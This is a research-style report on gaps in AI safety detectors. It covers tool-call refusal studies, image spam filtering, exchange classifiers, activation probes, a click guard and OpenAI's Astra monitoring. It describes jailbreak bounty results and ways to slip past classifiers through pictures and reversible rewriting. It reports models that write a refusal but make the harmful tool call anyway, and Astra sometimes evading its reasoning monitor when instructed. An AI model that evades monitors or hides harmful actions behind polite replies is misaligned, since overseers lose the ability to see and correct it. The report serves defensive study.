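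A simpler reason not to read much into this is that the models had no sign of the enforcement until the program denied a call. One forbidden attempt was enough to count a run as unsafe, so the run had usually failed by then. A warning in advance might have had more effect. The experiment does show that a check that reads tool calls can prevent harm without making the model any less likely to attempt it.

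### Refusals that don't carry over

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, largely avoid the uncertainty about timing. They gave seven fairly small open models a tool that fetches a web page. Each of 296 harmful requests included the address of a relevant page, and the researchers recorded whether the model called the tool before it had seen the page. In 33.6% of the harmful calls, the model wrote a genuine refusal in the same turn as the call. This share ranged from zero for one model to 47% for another. The model presumably wasn't reacting to the contents of the page when it refused, because the page hadn't arrived.

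These calls were less serious than the ones in the GAP benchmark, since fetching a public web page harms nobody by itself. But on average across the models, 74.5% of the harmful requests that led to a call ended in a harmful answer.

The models called the tool for 8% to 90% of harmful requests, compared with 95% to 100% of requests simply to summarise the same page. So some caution carries over to tool calls, but unreliably. Safety warnings in the system prompt and in the tool's description lowered the rate for harmful requests by about 14 points on average, but with both in place the models still made the call for 6% to 72% of them.

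In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) ask the slightly different question of whether a model that refuses a request in an ordinary chat will also refuse it when it has tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts covering finance, healthcare, education and law, in sets of three. Each set poses the same request as a chat message, as a task for a model with tools, and as a task with tools and adversarial wording. They tested each of five open models on 384 harmful sets. Fixed rules for 20 forbidden actions determined which tool calls were unsafe.

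Their main measure is how often a model that refused a request in chat made an unsafe tool call for the same request once it had tools.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after chat refusal, ordinary wording | Unsafe call after chat refusal, adversarial wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
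| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat but made unsafe tool calls for about 150 of those 289. Llama refused almost exactly as often in chat but made unsafe calls for far fewer of the requests it had refused. A high refusal rate in chat is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will behave with tools. Model size doesn't explain the differences, because of the two smallest models, one has the lowest rate and the other the second highest.

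Command R's low figure makes it look safer than it was, because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests. Every one of those calls was unsafe. Much of Claude's apparent safety in the GAP benchmark likewise came from taking few actions.

A safety reminder reduced how often every model made unsafe calls for requests it had refused in chat. The rate fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama, but only to 39% for Qwen.

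This comparison changes the wording as well as the channel, because the prompts for models with tools mention specific tools and the chat prompts don't. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the new wording, so some of the 52% might disappear if the wording stayed the same. The picture experiment kept every word, which makes it better evidence about the channel itself, although it tested requests instead of actions.

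### Why the refusals fail

Gupta and colleagues also looked for an explanation inside the models. They compared each model's internal numerical state on harmful and harmless chat requests, and used the average difference as a "refusal direction". They could then measure how strongly that direction was active just before the model responded.

The signal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and a weaker signal was associated with unsafe calls in all five. Given one run with an unsafe call and one without, the score would rank them correctly 76% to 86% of the time. This suggests that an activation probe could detect some risk from a tool call without reading the call, but those errors would make it a fairly poor detector by itself.

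Restoring the signal to its level in chat reversed 90% of the unsafe calls in Gemma but only 13% to 34% in the other four models. In most of these reversals, the model stopped calling tools rather than making a safer call. Strengthening the signal enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also suppressed legitimate tool use or reduced the output to gibberish. So the weaker signal is probably part of the reason the models failed to refuse, but not all of it.

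If written refusals and tool calls depend on some of the same mechanisms inside a model, training the model to refuse in words should also reduce harmful tool calls. Nawal and colleagues tested this by training each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with normal answers. The training examples contained no tool calls, and none of the harmful requests appeared in the later test.

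Training reduced harmful tool calls in three models. The rate fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral Nemo, 54.8 in Hermes 3 and only 19.6 in Llama 3.1 8B, and all three still called the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. These are large improvements for a small amount of training, but the models had started at roughly 90%, 85% and 70%, so their harmful call rates were still roughly 30%, 30% and 50%.

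The other four models gave no clear result. Two stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, so they hadn't learned to tell harmful calls from harmless ones. One kept repeating the same tool-call markers, and one made fewer harmful calls but also dropped to about 81% on harmless requests. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, with a single recipe, so another attempt might have gone better or worse. The result shows that text training can affect tool calls, but it gives developers little reason to rely on such training.

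### A failed refusal and an unread call

These three studies measured what the models did. None of them put a text-only output classifier around an agent and counted what it missed. A model's refusals can fail to carry over to tool calls, a detector can miss those calls, and either failure can occur without the other.

Suppose an AI office assistant has access to payroll records that most employees may not see. An employee asks for a colleague's salary, and the assistant writes "I can't share that" but queries the payroll system anyway. Training might correct the model's failure to refuse. But if the output classifier receives only the written reply, it can't detect the query, and training the model doesn't change what the classifier receives.

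Uninspected tool calls and failed refusals make each other worse. An uninspected tool-call channel would do little damage if the model always refused harmful calls, and failed refusals would matter less if a detector caught every harmful call. In the earlier formula, (1 − *d*) × *s*, a classifier that receives only replies has a *d* of zero for harm that appears only in the call. The studies of refusal give only a rough idea of *s*, the share of undetected attempts that succeed, because their tools were simulated or read-only and an unsafe call may not give the user anything useful.

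A polite refusal also makes the coverage gap harder to notice. An operator who samples conversations and reads only the replies would count the payroll case as a success. A text classifier would also pass the reply, correctly, because "I can't share that" is an acceptable thing to say.

A detector that inspects only tool calls also leaves a gap, because it misses harmful answers given in text. In Nawal and colleagues' test, Mistral 7B called the web tool for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, so anyone who monitored only its calls would have thought it by far the safest of the seven models. But it often answered from memory instead, and when those answers are included, it responded harmfully to 67.2% of the requests.

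### Generated pictures and speech

None of these four studies tests pictures or speech that a model produces, which are the closest match to the case of an output classifier that reads only part of the output. Zhang and colleagues put text into pictures that a user sends, and the tool-call studies score only text and calls. A direct measurement would need to run the same classifier on the same harmful answers as text and as pictures or speech. It would also need harmless answers in both forms, to show whether any loss of protection came from the classifier being unable to read the new form or from judging it inaccurately.

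Some classifiers do judge pictures. Zhang and colleagues point to *SafeVision* (2026), which lets an operator supply the list of forbidden categories when the classifier runs, and to other detectors that examine text and pictures together. They also note that a new multimodal classifier usually differs from older ones in both its inputs and its training, so a better benchmark score can't show how much of the gain came from the added inputs.

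How much protection is lost with speech depends largely on how the system produces it. Some voice assistants write a reply as text and pass it to a separate program that reads it aloud, so a text classifier can check the words first. If a model generates sound directly, there may be no text to check unless the operator transcribes it. The picture experiment gives no estimate of how accurate such a transcript would be, or how many harmful answers a classifier would miss because of transcription errors.

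A little indirect evidence suggests that new channels start out with weaker protection. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o refused harmful text more reliably than its predecessor, but that its new audio channel added a way to attack it that the older model didn't have. That finding concerns the model's own behaviour in 2024, so it can't be used as a detection rate for speech today. Developers may well have improved the model's refusals in audio since then, but that work would not have improved a text-only classifier that checks the model's inputs or outputs.

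## What happened when spam moved from text into images?

Images carried about 1% of spam in 2005 and somewhere between a third and two-thirds of it by early 2007. The share then fell sharply within months, as filters began to inspect images and spammers moved to other formats. These spammers were real adversaries who kept reacting to the defence, whereas the experiments on AI models used fixed sets of requests.

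### From words to pictures

The first spam filters searched the subject and body of an email for suspicious words, as Fumera, Pillai and Roli explain in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images* (2006). Senders misspelled the words, and researchers turned to classifiers that learned from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Up to this point, senders were disguising text that the filters still received.

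Some senders then stopped disguising their words and put them into attached pictures. Most email programs displayed these automatically, so the recipient saw the advertisement while the filter received only unrelated or random text. This channel substitution spread quickly. IronPort, an email security company, estimated that 1% of spam used pictures in 2005 and 21% did in July 2006, according to United Press International's *Image spam grows to 20 percent of spam* (2006).

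Filter makers responded by computing a signature from each known spam picture and blocking exact copies. Redmond Channel Partner's *Image Attachments for Spam Decline* describes how senders then circulated tools that changed each copy slightly, which changed its signature. Some filters also began to use optical character recognition (OCR) to extract the words. By early 2007, senders had gone back to obfuscation, distorting the writing inside the pictures so that people could read it but software struggled to.

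In June 2007, IronPort saw its first spam attack that used PDF attachments. Other spammers put their images on free photo-sharing sites and emailed only a link. Within weeks, these links went from almost nothing to about 5% of all spam. They were hard to block because people also used the same sites for holiday photographs.

The table shows the share of spam that used images at different times. The figures for January and summer 2007 come from The Register's *Spammers dump images, switch to PDF files*.

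| Period | Share of spam that used pictures | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1% | IronPort |
| April to August 2006 | 25% | Fumera and colleagues' own mailboxes |
| July 2006 | 21% | IronPort |
| January 2007 | Up to two-thirds | The Register |
| April 2007 | 33% | IronPort |
| June 2007 | 20% | IronPort |
| Summer 2007 | About 15% | The Register |

These figures don't form a single trend, because each company measured the mail its own customers received. In the same summer, for example, MessageLabs estimated that PDFs made up about 30% of spam, while Symantec estimated 2% to 7% and McAfee 2.6%. IronPort's figures are safer to compare with each other, and they still show a steep rise followed by a fall of more than a third in two months.

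### Extracting the words

Fumera and colleagues treated the writing in a picture as another encoding of the email's text. They ran commercial OCR software on each attached picture and passed the extracted words to a text classifier trained only on email subjects and bodies. In the earlier notation, they changed the read *r* and kept the rule *f*.

They tested this on about 21,000 spam emails from their own mailboxes, around 4% of which had pictures, and on a public collection of about 143,000, around 10% of which did. The legitimate mail came from a public archive of emails from the energy company Enron. They sorted everything by date so that the classifier trained on older mail than it was tested on, since a random split would have made the classifier look better than it was.

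The next table shows the share of image spam in the researchers' own mail that the classifier missed with its largest vocabulary. Each row is for a different limit on how much legitimate mail the classifier could block.

| Limit on false positives | Email text only | Email text and picture text | Picture text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.7% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| 3% | 14.3% | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| 1% | 36.9% | 25.3% | 19.0% |

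Adding the picture text cut the misses by about half at the loosest limit and by about a third at the strictest. On the public collection, misses at the strictest limit fell less, from 30% to 25%. The results were about the same when the researchers transcribed the pictures by hand, so OCR errors hardly mattered.

Perhaps more surprisingly, the first column shows that a classifier that received no picture text caught 63% of the picture spam, even at the strictest limit. Many senders had left telltale words in the body of the email, so their move to pictures was incomplete. When Zhang and colleagues put AI requests into pictures, the accompanying text contained no such clues.

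At the strictest limit, reading the text in pictures also made the classifier miss about 4% of the picture spam that it would otherwise have caught, though the additional spam it caught far outnumbered these misses. The tests couldn't measure how often the classifier would mistake legitimate pictures for spam, because none of the Enron emails had any pictures. Fumera and colleagues argue that people rarely send a whole legitimate message as a picture. That is plausible, but a filter would also have to handle scanned invoices and party invitations.

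The paper also reports that spammers weren't yet distorting the text in images, but correctly predicts that they would start.

### Matching pictures to known spam

A filter can also recognise a picture without reading the text in it. *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection* (Wang, Josephson and colleagues, 2007) describes a method that relies on spammers sending pictures in large batches. The copies differ slightly but look alike to a person. If an ordinary filter, a decoy email account or a recipient identifies one copy, software can search for the others.

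The Princeton researchers built three filters, each of which turns a picture into a list of numbers. One list records how much of each colour the picture contains, another its coarse pattern of light and dark, and the third the directions of its edges. The distance between two pictures *X* and *Y* is the sum of the differences between their lists:

*d*(*X*, *Y*) = Σ |*X*ᵢ − *Y*ᵢ|

The filter then needs a threshold for how close a new picture must be to a known spam picture to be flagged. Wang and colleagues measured the distance from each known spam picture to 100,000 ordinary pictures and used the smallest distance as its threshold. If the most similar ordinary picture is at a distance of 0.4, the filter flags any new picture closer than 0.4 to the spam picture. The researchers set the threshold from ordinary pictures because these change little over time, whereas spam changes constantly.

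The researchers collected 1,071 spam pictures in 178 batches between December 2006 and February 2007. They gave the system one picture from a batch as known spam and checked whether it could find the rest among 10 million photographs from Flickr. Each filter alone found 82% to 85% of the spam. The researchers then combined the filters in three ways.

| Rule for flagging a picture | Spam detected | Ordinary photographs flagged |
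|---|---|---|
| All three filters agree | 63.6% | 0 |
| Two of the three agree | 88.9% | About 72 |
| Any one filter is enough | 96.1% | About 17,300 |

Voting among the filters detected more spam than any single filter and wrongly flagged fewer than one photograph in 100,000. Wang and colleagues think the filters did well partly because spammers were cautious about altering their pictures, which had to stay readable.

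Still, the test was favourable to the method. The researchers removed batches with only one picture, which the system could never match to anything. Flickr photographs probably also look less like advertisements than the logos, charts and scanned documents in office email do, so the false positive rate might be higher in a company's inbox. The system also always needs another detector, or a person, to identify the first picture in a batch.

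### Distorted writing and the rest of the filter

*Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2007) measured how distorting text in images affected a spam filter that used OCR. SpamAssassin, a popular open-source filter, adds up points from many rules and labels an email as spam if the total passes a threshold, which is 5 by default. The OCR rule adds 3 points if it finds a listed keyword in an image.

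The researchers took 1,779 real spam emails and replaced their pictures with artificial ones. When the text in the pictures was undistorted, the OCR rule recognised every picture. They then applied three kinds of distortion that kept the words readable to people. At full strength, two of these reduced the rule's detection rate to zero and the third reduced it to about 66%.

But in its most effective configuration, SpamAssassin as a whole still caught between 75% and 90% of the emails with fully distorted images. Its other rules could still check the email's wording, whether its source was on a blacklist and whether other users had reported similar messages.

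The results on about 2,000 emails with their original pictures were similar. SpamAssassin caught 80.8% without the OCR rule and 86.8% with it, so the rest of the filter accounted for most of the detection. The OCR rule only ran a simple keyword search on the extracted text, and a better classifier might have gained more than six percentage points.

### Why image spam declined

Staff at MessageLabs, McAfee and IronPort, which all sold filters, told reporters in 2007 that detection of picture spam had improved and that senders were changing tactics as a result. The companies had an interest in this explanation, but the timing supports it. IronPort's figure had already fallen from 33% to 20% when the company saw its first PDF attack, so PDFs can't have caused that fall. Links to hosted pictures made up only about 5% of spam, so they could explain less than half of the 13-point drop.

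Some of the improvement came from a crude measure. According to MessageLabs, a number of large businesses blocked every email with an image attachment. This closes the channel without any need to judge what the images contain, but it also blocks legitimate pictures.

The bandwidth needed to send pictures is a weaker explanation. IronPort estimated that picture spam was more than seven times as large as text spam, but Wang and colleagues point out that most spammers used botnets. These networks of hijacked computers gave them plenty of bandwidth. PDFs also tended to be much larger than the pictures they replaced, so switching to them was unlikely to save bandwidth.

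Legibility probably mattered more. Each added distortion made a picture harder for software to read but also made the advertisement look worse, while a PDF could look clean and professional. Many companies also required their email systems to let PDFs through, so blocking them all would have stopped mail those companies needed. But recipients had to open the attachment, and a Symantec director doubted at the time that many would.

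Enforcement against stock fraud might also have contributed, since most image spam in mid-2006 promoted stocks that the senders hoped to manipulate. But neither The Register nor Redmond Channel Partner mentions enforcement, and by 2007 the technique had spread to advertisements for drugs and other products. Enforcement that made senders quit also wouldn't explain why so many of them switched formats instead.

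Better filtering and blanket blocking are therefore the most convincing reasons why senders moved away from pictures. It is much less clear how many switched to PDFs. If MessageLabs was right that PDFs made up 30% of spam, PDFs replaced a large part of the lost picture spam, but if McAfee's 2.6% was closer, they replaced very little. These figures are all shares of a changing total, so a falling share doesn't prove that senders sent fewer pictures.

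### Phishing with QR codes

Criminals now use a similar technique in phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or other sensitive information. They put the link in a QR code, so a filter that searches the text for dangerous links doesn't find it.

Microsoft counted 7.6 million QR code phishing attacks in January 2026 and 18.7 million in March, the most in at least a year. By June, the number had fallen to 8.3 million, about the level of mid-2025, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that QR code phishing declined further in the third quarter, although email phishing overall rose sharply at the quarter's end.

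Most senders put the code inside an attachment, so a filter has to open the file, find the picture and decode it. PDFs carried 79% of the attacks in April but 58% in June, while the share in Word documents rose to 40%. Microsoft has seen the two formats trade places repeatedly over the past year and thinks senders rotate between them. Attacks with the code in the email body rose by 336% in March but almost disappeared in the next quarter.

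Security companies still report very different rates of QR-code phishing. Microsoft's totals imply that QR codes appeared in about 0.7% of the phishing emails it detected in March. ESET's *How QR-code phishing can slip past corporate security measures* puts the share at 11% for the first half of 2026. The two companies have different customers and probably count phishing differently, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for email in general.

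ESET's defence resembles the one that Fumera and colleagues tested. Its scanner looks for QR codes in most types of file, decodes the links and passes them to the detectors that already check ordinary links. This should be easier than reading distorted writing, because a sender who distorts a QR code too much also stops the victim's phone from reading it. But a victim who scans the code moves from a work computer to a personal phone, which may have weaker protection.

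The recent fall in QR code attacks is better evidence about enforcement than the events of 2007. In March 2026, Microsoft, Europol and other partners disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that rents out phishing tools. Phishing linked to it fell from an average of 15.1 million messages a month in late 2025 to 1.2 million in June. Microsoft connects this with the decline in QR code attacks, but Tycoon2FA can account for only part of that decline. The service was behind 20% of QR code campaigns in March and 14% in June. If those shares also hold for individual attacks, it accounts for about 2.6 million of the 10.4 million drop, or a quarter. Other senders must also have cut back or changed methods. Malicious calls through Microsoft Teams rose over the same months, though that doesn't prove the same people were making them.

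### From a human reader to a model

Misusing an AI system through pictures requires a model that can handle them, whereas spam needs a person to read it, and people can read almost anything.

That dependence gives the defender an option that email filters lacked in 2007. Distorted writing worked against OCR because people could read it much better than the software could. In an AI system, a model reads the request, and the operator can use a model of similar ability as the detector. If the main model can read a distorted request, the detector often can too, although running a second capable model on every picture costs more than running a small text classifier. This applies less to outputs, because a person receives the answer and may read something the detector can't.

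The recipient's motives also differ. Someone who receives PDF spam has little reason to open it, which limits what the spammer gains. Someone misusing an AI system wants the answer and will gladly open a file or retype a page to get it, so inconvenience that would ruin a spam campaign may barely slow them down.

Near-duplicate detection probably transfers only partly to AI misuse. Spammers have to send thousands of similar pictures, so catching one helps catch the rest. A single misuser may need only a few exchanges, each with different content. The method would be more useful if many people copied the same picture from a forum.

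False alarms are also a bigger problem for AI providers, because misuse is rare, whereas Wang and colleagues put spam at about 80% of email. The most permissive of the Princeton rules would therefore be harder to justify in an AI system.

Spam recipients could also see the pictures in their inboxes, and their complaints and reports showed filter makers what the filters had missed. When an AI system gives a harmful answer through a channel that classifiers don't inspect, the only person who sees it may be the one who asked for it.

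SpamAssassin's results suggest that AI providers shouldn't rely only on reading content. SpamAssassin caught most emails with pictures it couldn't read because other rules checked where the emails came from and what other users had reported. An AI provider could likewise look at an account's history, which doesn't change when a request moves from text to a picture. But such evidence may be weaker for AI misuse, because a careful misuser with a new account leaves far fewer traces than a spammer who sends thousands of messages.

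## Can a defence be made to cover every channel?

An operator can use detectors to inspect every channel it knows about, but no single method covers them all. A detector may also fail to recognise harmful material that it receives. The table compares five ways to extend what a detector inspects.

| Method | What it adds to the read | Main cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting pictures or speech to text | The words they contain | Transcribing every picture and recording | Misread words, and anything that isn't words |
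| Multimodal classifier | The pictures or sound themselves | More computing and different false alarms | Formats that it doesn't accept |
| Exchange classifier | The request alongside the answer | Rechecking the conversation as the answer grows | Tasks spread over several conversations |
| Activation probe | The model's internal state | Access to that state, and new training for each model | Harm that leaves no clear trace there |
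| Check before a tool call runs | The action itself | Interruptions to legitimate work | Harm that builds up over several actions |

### Pictures and speech

The simplest fix is to run optical character recognition on pictures and speech recognition on recordings, then pass the resulting text to the existing classifier. Recognition errors hardly mattered when Fumera and colleagues did this with picture spam, but Biggio and colleagues found that some distortions defeated a similar rule.

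A transcript also leaves out everything except words. If someone photographs a machine and asks aloud how to take it apart, the transcript contains the question but not the photo. When a model generates speech directly, a detector can't judge a sentence until the system has produced and transcribed it, so the operator must either delay the audio briefly or let the user hear the start of a harmful answer.

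A multimodal classifier needs no transcript and can assess objects and layout as well as words. GuardReasoner-VL blocked harmful requests equally often whether they were presented as text or as pictures, which shows that this approach can work for clear writing. But a classifier for text and pictures cannot check sound. The operator could send it only exchanges that include pictures, so that people who only type would face no extra false alarms. This would require maintaining two classifiers.

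### Requests and answers together

Anthropic's older safeguards used one classifier for requests and another for outputs, and they missed harm that was visible only when a request and its output were read together. Cunningham and colleagues tested an exchange classifier as a replacement. It judges the request first, then rechecks the conversation in batches of tokens as the model writes. The researchers took the kind of classifier they already used for requests and gave it the answers as well, with no special training for this.

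Outside testers were paid to try to break both systems so that the two could be compared. The top reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. Testers had to find a single technique that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it satisfied at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unguarded model's answer. A technique that worked on more than five of the questions was classed as a serious failure of the safeguards.

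The testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries against the older system and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the testers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one technique worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older system because it checked outputs with a larger model. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the larger model rather than from reading the whole exchange. The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much, because robustness depended mainly on the classifiers in earlier tests.

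The number of failures is also too small for the result to be conclusive, though it favours the exchange classifier. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would be expected to produce about four serious failures, and two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in five.

Evading a classifier can also make the answers an attacker gets less accurate. Two evasion techniques lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, even though neither disguised the output so that it could be understood only with the request. An exchange classifier might force attackers into heavier disguises that damage the answers more, but Cunningham and colleagues didn't measure this. They warn that someone could probably find a technique that reduces accuracy less, because one of the two lowered it much more than the other.

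None of this shows how well an exchange classifier handles other media, because the researchers report no separate results for pictures, speech or tool calls.

### Making the wider read affordable

Running a capable classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues next built a cascade. A classifier about a third the size of the main one checks everything and passes on roughly 10% of traffic for a closer look.

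The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. But the researchers attribute a threefold reduction to the updated main classifier alone, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade itself. The small classifier accounted for 77% of the remaining compute because it had to check everything.

Testers in the bounty programme found five serious failures in 569,000 queries, but no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the programme's result depended on who did the testing.

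The researchers then replaced the small classifier with an activation probe. While a language model writes, it computes a long list of numbers for each token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z*ₜ = **w** · **a**ₜ + *b*

Here **a**ₜ is the list of the model's internal numbers at token *t*, **w** is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Since the model has already computed **a**ₜ, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

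Training such a probe is awkward because the labels describe whole exchanges, while the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful answer might begin with the same innocent paragraph as a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout that paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful yet. The researchers therefore weight the training error at each token by

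λₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z̄*ₛ)

where *z̄*ₜ is the average of *z* over the latest 16 tokens and the sum runs over all scored positions *s* in the exchange. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so the innocent opening does little to distort the training. A confident false alarm gets a heavy weight. That is sensible for a live system, in which one false alarm cuts off the rest of a legitimate answer.

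The probe did well on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work was not in the training data. It missed about 1.4% of the attacks, slightly more than a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and fewer than the small classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. The researchers chose the best mixture using the same data they scored it on, which slightly inflates the result, but a plain average did almost as well.

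For exchanges that the probe passes on to the Haiku classifier, the final system weights the two scores almost equally:

*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

The next table compares the four systems. Computing figures are relative to the older system, and the last column shows the share of live traffic that each system refused or would have refused.

| System | Serious failures | Test queries | Computing | Live traffic refused |
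|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system needed about 40 times less computing than the single exchange classifier. Its refusal rate is low, but not the lowest of the four.

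Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious failure, which took 30 hours and didn't work on all eight questions. The cascade's failure rate would have produced fewer than two serious failures in the same number of attempts, so this result doesn't show that the final system is safer. Cunningham and colleagues don't report whether the experts who broke the cascade could break the final system.

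Together, the three newer systems had 8 serious failures in 993,000 queries, less than half the older system's rate. The combined result is firmer evidence than any one row, although the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards along the way. Cunningham and colleagues presented the work at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, but they all worked at Anthropic and were testing the company's own systems.

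They also mention that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes worked as jailbreaks during development and testing, because even a perfect classifier is useless if the system doesn't run it properly. Anderson's 1972 requirement that a check must always be invoked applies here too.

### Checking an action before it happens

A tool call can be easier to check than an answer, because it often has a fixed name and fixed fields. The operator of the office assistant with access to payroll records could forbid it to look up anyone except the person asking. A program can enforce that rule before the query reaches the payroll system, without estimating how harmful the query is.

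Exact rules are much harder to write for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. An instruction to click 450 pixels across and 320 pixels down could open a calendar or delete a customer's account, depending on what is on the screen, so a check on the action has to read the screen too. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for such agents. The paper is mainly about agents that misperceive the screen, by accident or because someone has tampered with the image, but the guard also illustrates this broader requirement for checking actions.

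Before each click, the guard receives the screenshot, the position of the click and the model's stated reasoning. It crops the screenshot around the click and compares the crop with examples of permitted and restricted buttons. It also compares the reasoning with examples of acceptable and unacceptable intentions. If the closest match in either comparison is a restricted button or an unacceptable intention, the guard blocks the click.

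The defence needs both comparisons because many buttons look the same whether their use is harmful or not. In 20 scenarios with plain buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", the picture comparison caught none of the harmful clicks, while the reasoning comparison caught all of them and raised no false alarms. The reasoning comparison depends on the model giving an honest account of what it is doing.

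The guard was less accurate on 260 real screenshots of professional software. For each one, Liu and colleagues simulated one correct click and three wrong ones. Their best combination caught 87.4% of the wrong clicks but also blocked 11.2% of the correct ones. If that rate held in use and the errors were independent, a legitimate task of 20 clicks would finish without interruption only about 9% of the time. In another test of 13 scenarios, the guard blocked all seven harmful clicks and two of the six safe ones. One of the two safe clicks it blocked was an ordinary press of "Send", which can't be distinguished from a harmful one by checking the button alone.

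Each check took about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, which adds little delay because the agent itself may take from a fifth of a second to tens of seconds to choose an action.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge four limitations. The guard doesn't inspect what the agent types, so it can't distinguish a fraudulent email from a birthday greeting. It checks each click separately, so it would miss a harmful series of individually acceptable clicks. They didn't model an attacker who tries to fool the comparisons. The guard also recognises only buttons and intentions that resemble its stored examples. In a test of the text comparison, the classifier detected 96% of harmful instructions and allowed 98% of harmless ones when its examples came from the same collection of tasks, but it allowed none of the harmless ones when the examples came from a different collection.

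Other detectors can cover some of these blind spots. For example, a text classifier could check a typed email before the agent sends it, and a monitor with access to the whole session could look for harmful sequences of actions. A click guard would be a poor choice as the only safeguard.

### Wider reads in OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with several of these methods in place. It was the first model that the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

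OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers that monitor the model's internal state in higher-risk uses. If that state suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because internal patterns differ between models. All conversations also pass through a cascade, in which fast classifiers identify sensitive topics and a reasoning model determines what to block.

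According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI has extended its monitoring across conversations for users it considers high-risk. This can help catch tasks split into innocent-looking pieces, but only if the system can tell that the pieces belong together, which is harder when they come from different accounts.

Another monitor covers actions by reviewing the model's written reasoning and tool calls, along with the conversation, for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that this monitor covers all external use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost", but the system card lists an exception. Coverage and the ability to intervene also vary by product interface. The monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step, so a harmful action can finish before the monitor can intervene.

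Access to the model's reasoning doesn't guarantee useful evidence either, because a detector can't learn to find a harmful plan in reasoning that doesn't reveal it. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. However, OpenAI has seen no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

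The evidence that the whole arrangement works comes mostly from OpenAI. Four private testing companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it then added mitigations. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with safeguards in place and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for Sol. That score includes the model's own refusals, so it doesn't measure how much the wider reads contributed.

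The safeguards described for Astra don't necessarily apply to OpenAI's other models and products. OpenAI updated the system card several times in September, and on 22 September it added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rates both below Critical, and they use the safeguards of the GPT-5.6 generation. *Cybersecurity checks*, an OpenAI page for developers, lists GPT-6 Cyber as another Critical model. It also says that the safeguards for customers who connect their own software differ from those in Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

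### What the theory rules out

Even if detectors received everything, they couldn't guarantee a correct decision every time. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, prove this for detectors that judge the meaning of an output without access to the request. They make three assumptions:

- The model can carry out any reversible rewriting of its answer that the user asks for.
- The user may know how to reverse the rewriting, and the detector doesn't know which one they used.
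- A rewritten version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can recover the original.

For any harmless text *y* and any forbidden text *x* of permitted length, there is a reversible rewriting *g* such that *g*(*x*) = *y*. A detector that receives only *y* can't distinguish an ordinary answer from a disguised version of *x*. To guarantee that no forbidden meaning gets through, it would have to block *y*. The same argument applies to every other text, so the detector must either block everything or allow everything.

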